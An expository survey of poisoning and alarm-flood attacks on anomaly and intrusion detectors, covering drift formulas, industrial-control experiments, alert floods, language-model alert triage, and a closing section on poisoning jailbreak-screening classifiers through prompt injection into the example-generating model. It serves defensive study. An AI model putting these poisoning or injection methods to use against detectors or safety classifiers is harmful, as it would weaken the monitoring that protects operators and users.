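*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes how slow poisoning could work in indoor farming. The anomaly detector, an autoencoder, retrains on recent measurements because conditions change as the plants grow and the seasons pass. An attacker could add small anomalies and gradually enlarge them until the detector classified a damaging spike in humidity as normal. The legitimate changes would make these anomalies harder to notice. The paper makes a plausible case for the threat but gives the time required only as "N weeks".

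Researchers have studied this kind of attack on industrial control systems much less than evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The earlier poisoning studies it discusses concentrated on detectors that keep learning during operation, so they offer less evidence about detectors that learn once, from supposedly normal data.

Many robust detectors now exist, but *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that the vast majority need to know exactly what share of the training data is contaminated. This is a problem under attack because the attacker chooses the share. The MAD in ANTIDOTE doesn't need this figure, but it does need most of the measurements to be clean.

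Some newer detectors may also take longer to recover. The Abilene detector learned only from the previous week, so an attacker who stopped sending chaff would lose the benefit after the next clean week of training. A continually trained detector may keep a store of old examples and reuse them in every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that corrupting this store once can affect all later versions of the detector.

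Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen verdict when an input contains a particular trigger. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. The detectors worked almost normally on clean traffic, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. Using a median-based measure of spread would probably do little against such an attack, because ten records in a million needn't noticeably change the spread of the data.

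## How fast a retrained detector can be pushed off course

The Abilene experiments showed that slow poisoning can work, but not how many weeks it would take on a real network. For a simpler detector, a short calculation gives the effort an attacker would need.

This detector keeps a running average of past data, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new point is more than a distance r from it. A point is a list of numbers describing one event, such as a web request. With two numbers per event, the normal region is a circle of radius r. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how fast an attacker can move that circle towards a planned attack outside it.

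The detector starts with n clean points and learns from a new point only if it falls inside the circle. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at alarms, and a self-adjusting radius would give attackers something else to poison. The attacker can send new points but can't change or delete old ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the centre is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it.

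### Remembering and forgetting

The detector ignores points outside the circle, so the most effective attack point lies right on the edge, in the direction of the planned attack. It is then a distance r ahead of the centre. If the detector keeps all past data, the first attack point is one of n + 1 points in the average and moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the centre has moved

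D = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

To move the centre a distance D, the attacker therefore needs

i ≥ n(e^(D/r) − 1)

The number grows exponentially with the distance, as Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006.

A detector that forgets gives every new point the same weight, 1/n, and shrinks the weight of everything older to make room. Each attack point now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so the attacker needs only

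i = nD/r

With n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

| Distance the centre moves | All data kept | Old data forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 105 | 100 |
| 1r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

A long memory protects the detector well against attacks that look very different from normal traffic, but it hardly helps against an attack just outside the circle, where the attacker needs 105 points instead of 100.

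Forgetting old points is still useful because normal behaviour changes. Suppose legitimate traffic settles around a new average, still inside the circle. A detector that keeps its 1,000 old points needs 9,000 new ones before its centre has covered 90% of the distance, while the detector that forgets needs about 2,300. The gap widens as stored points accumulate, and a detector that has kept a million would need nine million new ones. Until the centre catches up, the detector raises false alarms and may miss attacks that resemble the old traffic.

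Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise. Doubling n doubles the attacker's work, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow a real change.

Other ways of forgetting have the same trade-off. A detector that always drops its oldest point would catch up with the legitimate change after only 900 new points. But an attacker could then move it 3r with about 1,700 points instead of 3,000, because each attack point replaces an original point well behind the moving centre. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average as the formula for forgetting.

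Kloft and Laskov had some hope for a rule that drops the stored point most similar to the new one, since this should keep the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved at a steady speed, and it moved faster when each point contained more numbers. With 100 numbers per point, this rule was less secure than ordinary forgetting.

### When honest data pull the centre back

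So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a shared network, honest traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the centre back towards its original position. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, the average movement per point is

[νr − (1 − ν)D] / n

The first term is the attacker's push, which stays constant. The second is the honest pull, which gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two balance at

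D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack points per honest point. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053r on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3r would take three attack points for every honest one, or 75% of the traffic. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential formula, which only implies that the attack is slow.

The guarantee is worthless if the attacker supplies all the data, as can happen in user-behaviour analytics, which models the habits of individual employees. Suppose an employee downloads an average of 100 files a day, and the system raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 50 above the average. If each new day has a weight of 1/30 in that average, an employee who always downloads the maximum can raise it to 350 in 150 days, after which 400 downloads in a day raise no alarm. If the system had started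 with 30 days of data and weighted every day equally, the same attack would take about 12 years. Comparing employees with their colleagues would help, because the average would then include honest data.

The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In reality, once the centre has moved, some honest points fall outside the circle. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit α on the share of honest points that the detector may reject. If the share exceeds α, the operator restores a safe earlier centre. The 2010 version of the paper also has the operator switch off learning for a while. With this rule, the average displacement can't exceed

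r × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5%, that is 0.058r, only slightly more than before.

To apply the rule, an operator has to measure the false positive rate before training on new data. Kloft and Laskov propose holding the data back, for 24 hours for example, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. They measured the rate on requests they knew to be harmless, and an operator would need a similar collection, kept up to date. The detector also becomes outdated if normal traffic changes while learning is switched off.

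### A test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random. They used 20 real exploits as the attacks. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and chose a radius at which one harmless request in 1,000 would raise an alarm.

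In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new traffic, and the detector stored 250 requests, dropping the most similar one each time it added another. The attacker had to replace between five and about 88 of the stored requests (2% to 35%), depending on the exploit. The centre moved roughly half as fast as the linear formula predicts. An attacker can't place a point exactly on the edge of the circle, because each point must correspond to a real request. The researchers approximated the best points by joining pieces of ordinary requests, which can produce long, conspicuous requests.

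They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need against a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the circle, so the required shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulations agreed closely with the theory. For the nearest exploit, the attack worked with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%. For the furthest, it worked with 16% and failed with 14%.

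On a site with a million honest requests a day, an attacker would need about 58,000 attack requests a day to hide the nearest exploit, which is less than one a second, and only about two a second to hide the furthest. Kloft and Laskov expect the cost of generating enough attack traffic on a highly visible site to be exorbitant, which seems too optimistic. The attacker's bigger problem might be that somebody notices the odd requests.

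The harmless requests in these simulations came from a fixed collection, so normal behaviour never changed. The experiments therefore measure how forgetting helps an attacker, but not how much it helps the detector.

### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Industrial control systems run water plants, power stations and factories. Sensors report measurements such as water levels to a controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. An attacker who makes a full tank look nearly empty can make the controller overflow it. A detector trained on normal readings should flag the false ones, unless the attacker has already poisoned it.

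*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) describes attempts to poison an autoencoder that raised an alarm when it reconstructed sensor readings badly. The simulated attacker could falsify a sensor's readings, but the controller and the detector received the same false values. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, and the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain.

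The simpler of two methods is interpolation. The attacker starts with the normal signal and tries one halfway between it and the target. If that raises an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. If not, the signal joins the training data as poison, the detector retrains, and the attacker takes the next step from there. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the target or the steps become negligible. The poison must not cause false alarms on normal data along the way. The second method works backwards through training to calculate how changing the poison would alter the trained detector.

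The researchers began with artificial waves that swung between −1 and 1. When the detector processed a whole wave at once, they could hide a distortion of up to 0.4, twice the alarm threshold, but this took more poison than original training data. The amount of poison grew roughly in proportion to both the size of the distortion and the size of the training set, much as in the formula nD/r. When the detector processed short overlapping sequences, as industrial detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant increase at the top of the wave, where the false signal leaves its normal range.

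Kravchik and Shabtai then used SWaT, a public dataset from a small water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for research. It records 51 sensor readings and machine states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. The researchers chose ten attacks that falsify a sensor reading.

They couldn't hide any of the ten attacks at full size, but they could hide four after shrinking them to between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poison because the shrunken attack was already below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three.

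Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are fairly robust. Physical laws tie the readings together, so a false water level also has to fit the flow of water into the tank. They also suspected that the network's small size helped, because it had too few adjustable parameters to learn the attack without getting worse at normal data.

### A second attempt

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same two methods and the same plant but had far more success. They tested seven of the ten attacks, all on water levels. Interpolation hid all seven when the detector looked at two time steps at once, and six when it looked at sequences of 10 to 30 steps. The false readings were off by 83% to 100% of the sensor's normal range.

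Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. The later study left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, including the most extreme one, whose readings differed from ordinary ones by more than 20 times the normal range. It simulated the attacks on normal recordings, because the recordings of the original attacks don't show the true water levels. It also changed the detector's last layer and the scaling of the data, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

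The second study makes the extra sensors look like a much weaker defence. In the first study, a detector that modelled four related signals resisted two attacks on the first tank's water level. In the second, a detector that modelled the same four signals accepted both attacks after 1 to 35 poison samples.

The attacks that interpolation hid each took between one and 39 poison samples. In these simulations, the detector retrained after each sample, and the next sample built on what the detector had just learned. At a plant that retrains weekly, 39 rounds would take nine months. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during a long attack, normal changes in the plant could undo the poison, and an operator would have more time to notice it. On artificial signals with no time limit, however, they could get the detector to accept almost any target.

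Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made many of the attacks fail or require more poisoned data. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false positives, so the default had been higher than necessary. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder but slightly worsened detection.

The third defence was to run two detectors, one using short sequences and one using long ones, and raise an alarm if either found an anomaly. On artificial signals, hiding a distortion of 0.5 took eight samples against the short-sequence detector alone, five against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together. The attack still succeeded, but it took many more samples than attacking the two detectors one after the other.

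### Frog-boiling

The title *Can't Boil This Frog* refers to the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in water that heats up slowly. In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues used the same idea in *The Frog-Boiling Attack* against network coordinate systems. These systems place each computer on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers on the map predicts how long messages take to travel between them. File-sharing programs can use the map to find nearby computers.

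Each computer adjusts its position using reports from others. To block false reports, researchers had added a filter that discards reports too different from recent ones. In tests by Chan-Tin and colleagues, attackers stayed within the filter's limits by changing their reported positions a little each time. On a test network of about 400 computers, the median error in the predicted delays was 11% without attackers. With 5% of the computers lying, it reached 57% after 14 hours. Random lies from 11% of the computers had caused an error of only about 22%, even with no filter.

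An attacker with 5% of the data could barely move the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector, because honest points kept pulling it back to the same place. In a coordinate system, a computer that has accepted a false position reports it to others, so some of the honest data also become wrong and the pull in the right direction weakens. A limit on the attacker's share protects a detector only if the rest of the data stay independent of the attack.

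### Detectors that keep learning

Recent intrusion detectors retain and discard what they have learned in more complicated ways. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) reports that some retrain from scratch on each new batch of data, while others adjust the existing model. Continual learning is meant to add new knowledge without losing the old. When human labels are scarce, some systems label new data themselves, so a poisoned detector could mislabel its own next training set.

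*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes change in this field as "permanent, partly adversarial", affecting both attacks and normal traffic. It is difficult to tell which changes are legitimate. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) describes SSF, a system that waits for a statistical test to show that traffic has changed significantly, then selects examples of the new pattern and discards outdated ones. This should help it follow real changes quickly, but the test doesn't identify who caused a change. An attacker who could produce a big enough change might get the detector to discard the old data that would otherwise limit how far it shifts.

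The detector in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) preserves earlier knowledge without reusing old traffic. It freezes parts of the model and combines old and new versions of the rest. The frozen parts may limit how far poisoned data can move the detector, much as old points do in a running average, although the design is meant to prevent forgetting rather than poisoning.

*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats forgetting old behaviour and learning malicious behaviour as separate problems. Its system looks for long-running intrusions in records of how programs, files and network connections affect one another. To avoid learning malicious behaviour, it transfers "suspicious states" as it learns. This should help when an early step of an intrusion looks suspicious, but it may help less against slow poisoning, where no single step has to look suspicious.

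## Floods of false alarms

An alarm flood buries real alerts under false ones. It can succeed even when the detector has learned nothing incorrect, because the people who read the alerts can read only so many in a day. In larger organisations, these people are the staff of a security operations centre.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. Its detector flags 99% of the attack events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real, even though the detector judges 99.9% of all events correctly. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

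P(attack | alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of events that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags. Because p is so small, f matters far more than d. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 1% of its alerts would be real, but cutting f to 0.01% would raise that share to 9%.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes an imaginary office that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. For two thirds of the alerts to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion record could flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators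 stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Real queues can be much worse than that. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that people perform worse when most alarms are false, but notes that few quantitative experiments have tested security analysts.

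Suppose the staff in the first example can review 1,000 alerts a day and pick them at random. On a normal day, a given real alert has a 99% chance of being read. If an attacker adds 9,000 false alerts, the chance falls to 10%.

An attack that sets off many alerts is harder to hide. With 20 alerts, the chance that somebody reads at least one is still 88%. The flood also leaves a backlog. A team that could review 1,110 alerts a day, 100 more than usually arrive, would need about three months to clear it.

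### Tools that set off alarms on purpose

Producing 9,000 false alerts was already easy in 2001. Snort, a free intrusion detector, compared network packets with a published list of rules, so anyone could read a rule and build a harmless packet that matched it. A tool called Stick automated this. Klemencic (2001), in *Re*, forwarded a message in which Stick's author said it could produce about 250 alarms a second, or 9,000 in 36 seconds. Stick's author also reported that the tool overloaded Snort until it dropped packets, and that RealSecure, a commercial detector, stopped working two seconds into the attack.

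Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called such attacks "squealing", after Snort's pig logo. Their own tool could imitate nearly all the attacks in Snort's rules. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood from Stick, and worried more about subtler uses. In "target conditioning", an attacker repeats an activity until the administrator investigates it and marks it as a false positive, then uses the same activity in a real attack. Patton and colleagues showed that they could set off the alerts but did not test whether administrators would respond this way.

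Stick's weakness was that it forged the source addresses of its packets. To open a TCP connection, the kind used for web pages and email, two computers first exchange three messages. A sender with a forged address can't complete the exchange, because the reply goes to a different address. Snort had been checking packets one at a time, so it didn't detect this. Nilsen (2001), in *RE*, a reply on Snort's mailing list, quotes an announcement by Snort's author, Martin Roesch, of a module that kept track of connections, which is called stateful inspection. With the right setting, Snort would ignore TCP attacks from Stick and a similar tool, Snot.

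Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, measured the difference with their own tool, Mucus. It could reliably trigger 949 of Snort's 1,243 rules:

| Type of traffic | Rules triggered without stateful inspection | Rules triggered with it |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 130 | 130 |
| ICMP | 80 | 80 |

UDP and ICMP have no opening exchange to check. An attacker can also open real TCP connections, but only from addresses that can receive the replies, so the defender can count or block those addresses. Cisco's product documentation page *State-Related TCP Exploits* still recommends stateful rules against Stick and Snot.

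Mutz and colleagues also sent the Mucus traffic to a commercial detector, Net Prowler, which raised alerts for only about 11% of it. Net Prowler then missed five of the seven real attacks they tried, so its low alert rate was not good evidence that it could resist false alarms.

MITRE has listed alarm floods since 2021 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry now also covers floods of minor events or actions by AI agents that a person has to review. It cites no incidents and lists the technique's maturity as "Feasible", while other entries are rated "Demonstrated" or "Realized".

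### From a full queue to a poisoned model

An overloaded team may raise the detector's alarm threshold, which removes the alerts with the lowest scores. But an attacker who knows the detector can make the flood score high, so the team may lose faint signs of real attacks and keep the false alarms. Operators plausibly do this under pressure, but the studies of Stick, squealing and Mucus didn't examine what operators did after a flood.

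There is better evidence that false alarms lead people to silence rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. In one typical change from 2022, a maintainer edited a rule that reported the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering the rule, so the maintainer changed it to ignore all machine accounts. The fix was reasonable, but the rule included no date or condition for reconsidering it.

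Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions like this 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions in rules that were the only ones covering a known attack technique did not last measurably longer or shorter than others, although there were only 71 of them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that exclusions persist because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert.

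Many of the exclusions would be easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could match 64.1% of those that named a file or folder by giving a program the right filename. The study doesn't show that attackers provoked any of the exclusions. It also covers a shared public collection, and companies may manage their own rules differently. But the findings make target conditioning more credible, because one successful round of false alarms could leave a gap in detection for years.

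The last step turns the queue into training data. Suppose the software closes every unread alert at midnight and records it as a "false positive", and the detector later trains on these records. On the day of the flood, the staff read about one of the ten real alerts, and the software labels the other nine harmless. Over 99.9% of the day's labels are correct, even though nine in ten attacks are mislabeled. Checking 100 random unread alerts would give only about a 10% chance of finding any of the nine.

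The packets in the flood did no harm, so their labels are correct, but they can still poison the model. In all seven comparisons by Mutz and colleagues, Snort raised an alert for both the real attack and its harmless imitation. A model that sees only the alerts would learn from 9,000 examples that such alerts are harmless. Similarly, the padded spam that poisoned SpamBayes was labeled correctly.

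Patton and colleagues say that operators often use past alarms that proved harmless to filter out later ones, so closed alerts can weaken a detector. They don't show an attacker exploiting this, and it is unclear how many organisations train on alerts that nobody has read. The software can easily avoid the problem by recording such alerts as "unread" and leaving them out of the training data.

### Email bombing

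Criminals also flood inboxes to hide things. In subscription bombing, an attacker enters the victim's email address in thousands of newsletter and registration forms. The resulting messages are genuine and come from legitimate senders, so there is little basis for a spam filter to block them. Attackers can use the same forms to make an innocent website send mail to spamtraps.

*Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) analysed 24 of these attacks on customers of a European email security company in late 2024. The victims, mostly senior managers, normally received fewer than ten emails an hour. During an attack they received 1,957 on average, at about 1,500 an hour. Half of the attacks happened on a Friday, and 80% began in the morning.

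Payer and Wüest looked closely at two managers at one company and found that Microsoft's filter would have let more than 70% of the messages into the inbox. When they tried a flooding service on their own mailboxes, only 24% of 3,930 messages got through, so the share that arrives depends heavily on the filter and on the service's list of websites. The cheapest list cost $1 per 1,000 emails. Payer and Wüest estimate that a victim would need almost two hours to clear up 1,000 messages, at a labour cost of about $38.

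The flood can hide a warning that the victim would normally notice. In one case from 2024, a victim found a confirmation for a fraudulently bought iPhone among the unwanted mail. According to its leaked chats, the ransomware group Black Basta instead filled people's inboxes and then phoned them, posing as the IT department and offering to install a spam filter. These cases show that criminals use floods to support other crimes, but not how often. Payer and Wüest only suspect that a fake support call was supposed to follow the flood sent to the two managers.

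Email bombing can also produce false reports from honest people. A victim who selects 2,000 unwanted messages and clicks "Report spam" reports up to 2,000 legitimate senders. Payer and Wüest warn that newsletter providers may be blocklisted as a result. If the victim also selects a warning from their bank, the filter may learn to treat such warnings as spam.

Payer and Wüest recommend limiting how much mail an inbox accepts from unfamiliar senders and grouping similar newsletters and password resets during an attack, but they didn't measure how well either works. A jump from ten to 1,500 emails an hour should make an attack easy to spot. Deciding which emails to hold back is harder, because the one order confirmation the victim needs to see may come from a shop they have never used.

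Automatic unsubscribing would help with only some of the mail. Only 34.4% of the messages in the case study had an unsubscribe link in the header, and early AI browsing agents successfully unsubscribed less than half the time.

### Shortening the queue

Grouping and rate limits can also protect a security team, depending on how the attacker builds the flood. These are the results for the team that can review 1,000 items a day, if the usual 1,010 alerts stay separate:

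| Flood of 9,000 alerts | Defence | Items to review | Chance that a given real alert is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 10,010 | 10% |
| Triggers 450 rules | One item per rule for the flood | 1,460 | 68% |
| Comes from 10 addresses | At most 20 alerts per address | 1,210 | 83% |
| Forges a new address each time | At most 20 alerts per address | 10,010 | 10% |

The second row assumes that the real alert stays outside the groups. If one of the 450 rules produced it, a reviewer might close it along with the 20 or so harmless alerts in its group.

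Grouping alerts by the rule that produced them could save reviewers a lot of work, but it could also hide an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,247 alerts sampled from a recorded four-day attack scenario. They came from only 20 rules, so a reviewer could look at 20 groups instead. One rule produced 187 alerts, all from the attack, and grouping them would lose little. Another rule, which reported ordinary encrypted connections, produced 273 harmless alerts and three from the attack. A reviewer who judged that group by a few examples would probably close all 276.

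An attacker can also exploit the order in which teams review alerts. Many teams look at the most serious alerts first, so an attacker can make the flood look serious or the real attack look minor. Mutz and colleagues did the latter. Their version of Snort reported only the first rule that a packet matched, so they altered a working attack to match a low-priority rule first.

Random sampling prevents the attacker from choosing which alerts get read, but it doesn't give the team more time to read them. If the team spent 100 of its daily reviews on a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise ignore, it would find one of the nine missed attacks about every ten days of flooding. The sample would be more useful for noticing that something odd was filling the queue.

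Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, try to protect the reviewer's attention. Their software periodically highlights selected alerts so that the others don't interrupt the reviewer. This may help reviewers judge the alerts they do look at, but the software still has to choose the right ones.

### Triage by language models

A flood of 9,000 alerts might not matter if software could read them all. Several recent studies have tested language models on triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst.

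Some of the tests are very small. A model in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) got a perfect score on six invented alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports two tests of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the first, the model classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly. It caught all 50 real attacks but wrongly escalated four of the 50 harmless alerts. At that rate, it would cut the 1,000 false alerts of a normal day to 80. In the second, it classified 31 of 35 alerts correctly, but the set had only five real attacks and the model missed one.

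Tsegai and colleagues ran a harder test that required the model to search the logs for evidence itself. Of their 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best one missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. If a detector had been trained on the best method's verdicts, about four in ten of its attack examples would have been labelled "harmless".

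The models often took a search that found nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of their searches returned any records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This could be a serious weakness during a flood, because a sensor that drops packets, as Snort did under Stick, may leave gaps in the logs that a model later searches. The study did not test the models on logs with gaps caused by a flood.

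Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. During its review, one method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

The researchers then designed AIDA, a system in which one group of agents gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another agent challenges it, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA can close an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It also did well with a small open model, so the improvement came largely from the procedure. However, the design drew on mistakes made on the same 1,247 alerts used to test it, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the results may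 be worse elsewhere.

With AIDA's error rates, the flood of 9,000 alerts would leave analysts with about 130 to read, and each real alert would have a 97% chance of reaching an analyst. But the harmless alerts in the test came from routine activity such as logins, and an attacker would make the flood look like real attacks. If AIDA passed on all 9,000, that chance would drop to about 11%, almost the same as without AIDA.

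A flood would also cost money. The five methods used between about 5,000 and 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per alert, so 9,000 extra alerts would use between 46 million and 301 million tokens. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attacks that overload an AI system or run up its costs with large numbers of ordinary requests. A security team could set a spending limit, but then some alerts would again go unread.

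## Poisoning the classifiers that screen prompts to language models

Companies that offer language models to the public often put a classifier in front of the model to block dangerous requests. People try to get past it with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Like spam filters, these classifiers have to keep up with new attacks, so operators retrain them on jailbreaks seen in use.

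Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and said it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve" its systems. According to its report on the safeguards, the company pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others. Text written by an attacker can arrive through any of these channels.

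### From one jailbreak to a thousand examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a quick way to retrain these classifiers. They argued that defences meant to resist every jailbreak keep failing, some within hours of their release. An operator could instead accept that a few jailbreaks will succeed, detect them afterwards, and block each type soon after its first case.

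A single example is too little to train on, because the classifier might learn its topic or wording and miss the trick. Peng and colleagues therefore used a second language model, the generator, to write more. It summarised how the observed jailbreak worked, then wrote similar prompts with other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 of these for each type of jailbreak, mixed them with harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained the classifier further on the mixture.

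After one example of each type of jailbreak, the method cut the success rate of those same jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and of variants the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The system refused slightly more harmless prompts than before. Generating more examples from each observed jailbreak greatly improved the defence, so the method works largely because it multiplies a small amount of outside data.

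### Eighteen poisoned references

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker writes some of the observed jailbreaks, which the researchers call references. The attacker can only submit jailbreaks, which the operator will label unsafe, and can't edit the harmless training examples or change any labels. Each submission has to work as a jailbreak, or the operator will never collect it.

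Such an attacker can poison the classifier even though the label on each reference is correct, because the generator is a language model that reads the attacker's text. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains instructions that the model follows. The poisoned references got the generator to write harmless prompts instead of new jailbreaks. The system labelled these prompts unsafe, like everything else the generator wrote, so each one worked like a false report that a harmless prompt was malicious.

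Checking that the references are real jailbreaks would not remove the poisoned ones. When Huang and colleagues used a language model to check them, it classified 97% of the poisoned references as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

The experiments used 900 references, 300 for each of three types of jailbreak. The generator turned them into 3,000 unsafe examples, 1,000 for each type, and the researchers added 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. On average, each reference produced

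α = 1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33

training examples. For a poisoning rate p in a training set of N examples, the attacker therefore needs

r = pN / α

poisoned references. A rate of 1% in 6,000 examples takes 18 references, which become about 60 examples. The true rate was somewhat lower, because the injection sometimes failed.

Tripling the attacker's data is a modest gain, but the gain could be much larger just after a new type of jailbreak appears. In the test by Peng and colleagues that started from one reference example of each type, a single poisoned reference could have influenced all 1,000 examples of its type. Whoever invents a jailbreak is also well placed to supply the first example of it. However, an operator with only one reference can easily have a person read it.

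### What the classifier learned to block

Huang and colleagues poisoned Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters. They tested it on harmless exam questions from MMLU, a collection that covers many subjects, and wrote the questions in five formats. JSON, HTML and YAML are ways of laying out text for computer programs. Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of the questions. With a poisoning rate of 1%, it blocked these shares:

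| Format the attacker targeted | Questions blocked in that format | Highest share blocked in any other format |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 0.3% |

The attack worked nearly as well on questions from a different exam, so the classifier had learned to recognise the format, not just particular questions. An application that sends all its requests as JSON would stop working.

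The attacker could also target a single subject. Across five subjects, the poisoned classifiers blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% of those on other subjects. The rate for the targeted subject ranged from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. Poisoning aimed at econometrics also affected other subjects, probably because econometrics overlaps with fields such as machine learning.

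A company might want the classifier to block prompts that mention a competitor, much as someone can use spamtraps to get an innocent mail server blocklisted. *Rapid Poison* gives two sets of figures for an attack on the name "ChatGPT". In the text, the classifier blocked 98% of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude, but a chart caption gives 95% for ChatGPT and less than 12% for Claude and Gemini. In other runs with smaller training batches, an attack on "Gemini" made the classifier block 98% of Gemini prompts and 56% of ChatGPT prompts. The attack consistently worked well on the chosen name, but the damage to other names depended heavily on how the researchers trained the classifier.

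In the runs with smaller batches, the poisoned classifiers still blocked fewer than 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. An operator who checked only the overall false positive rate would probably not notice the poisoning.

The figures for an attack on harmless prompts in general are harder to reconcile. The paper's introduction reports false positive rates of up to 88% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but a caption gives 39% to 50% at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. More poisoning should not lower the false positive rate, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups. The caption's range is safer to rely on because it covers four named test sets. Even at 39%, an operator would notice the problem quickly and might raise the threshold, which would make the classifier miss more jailbreaks.

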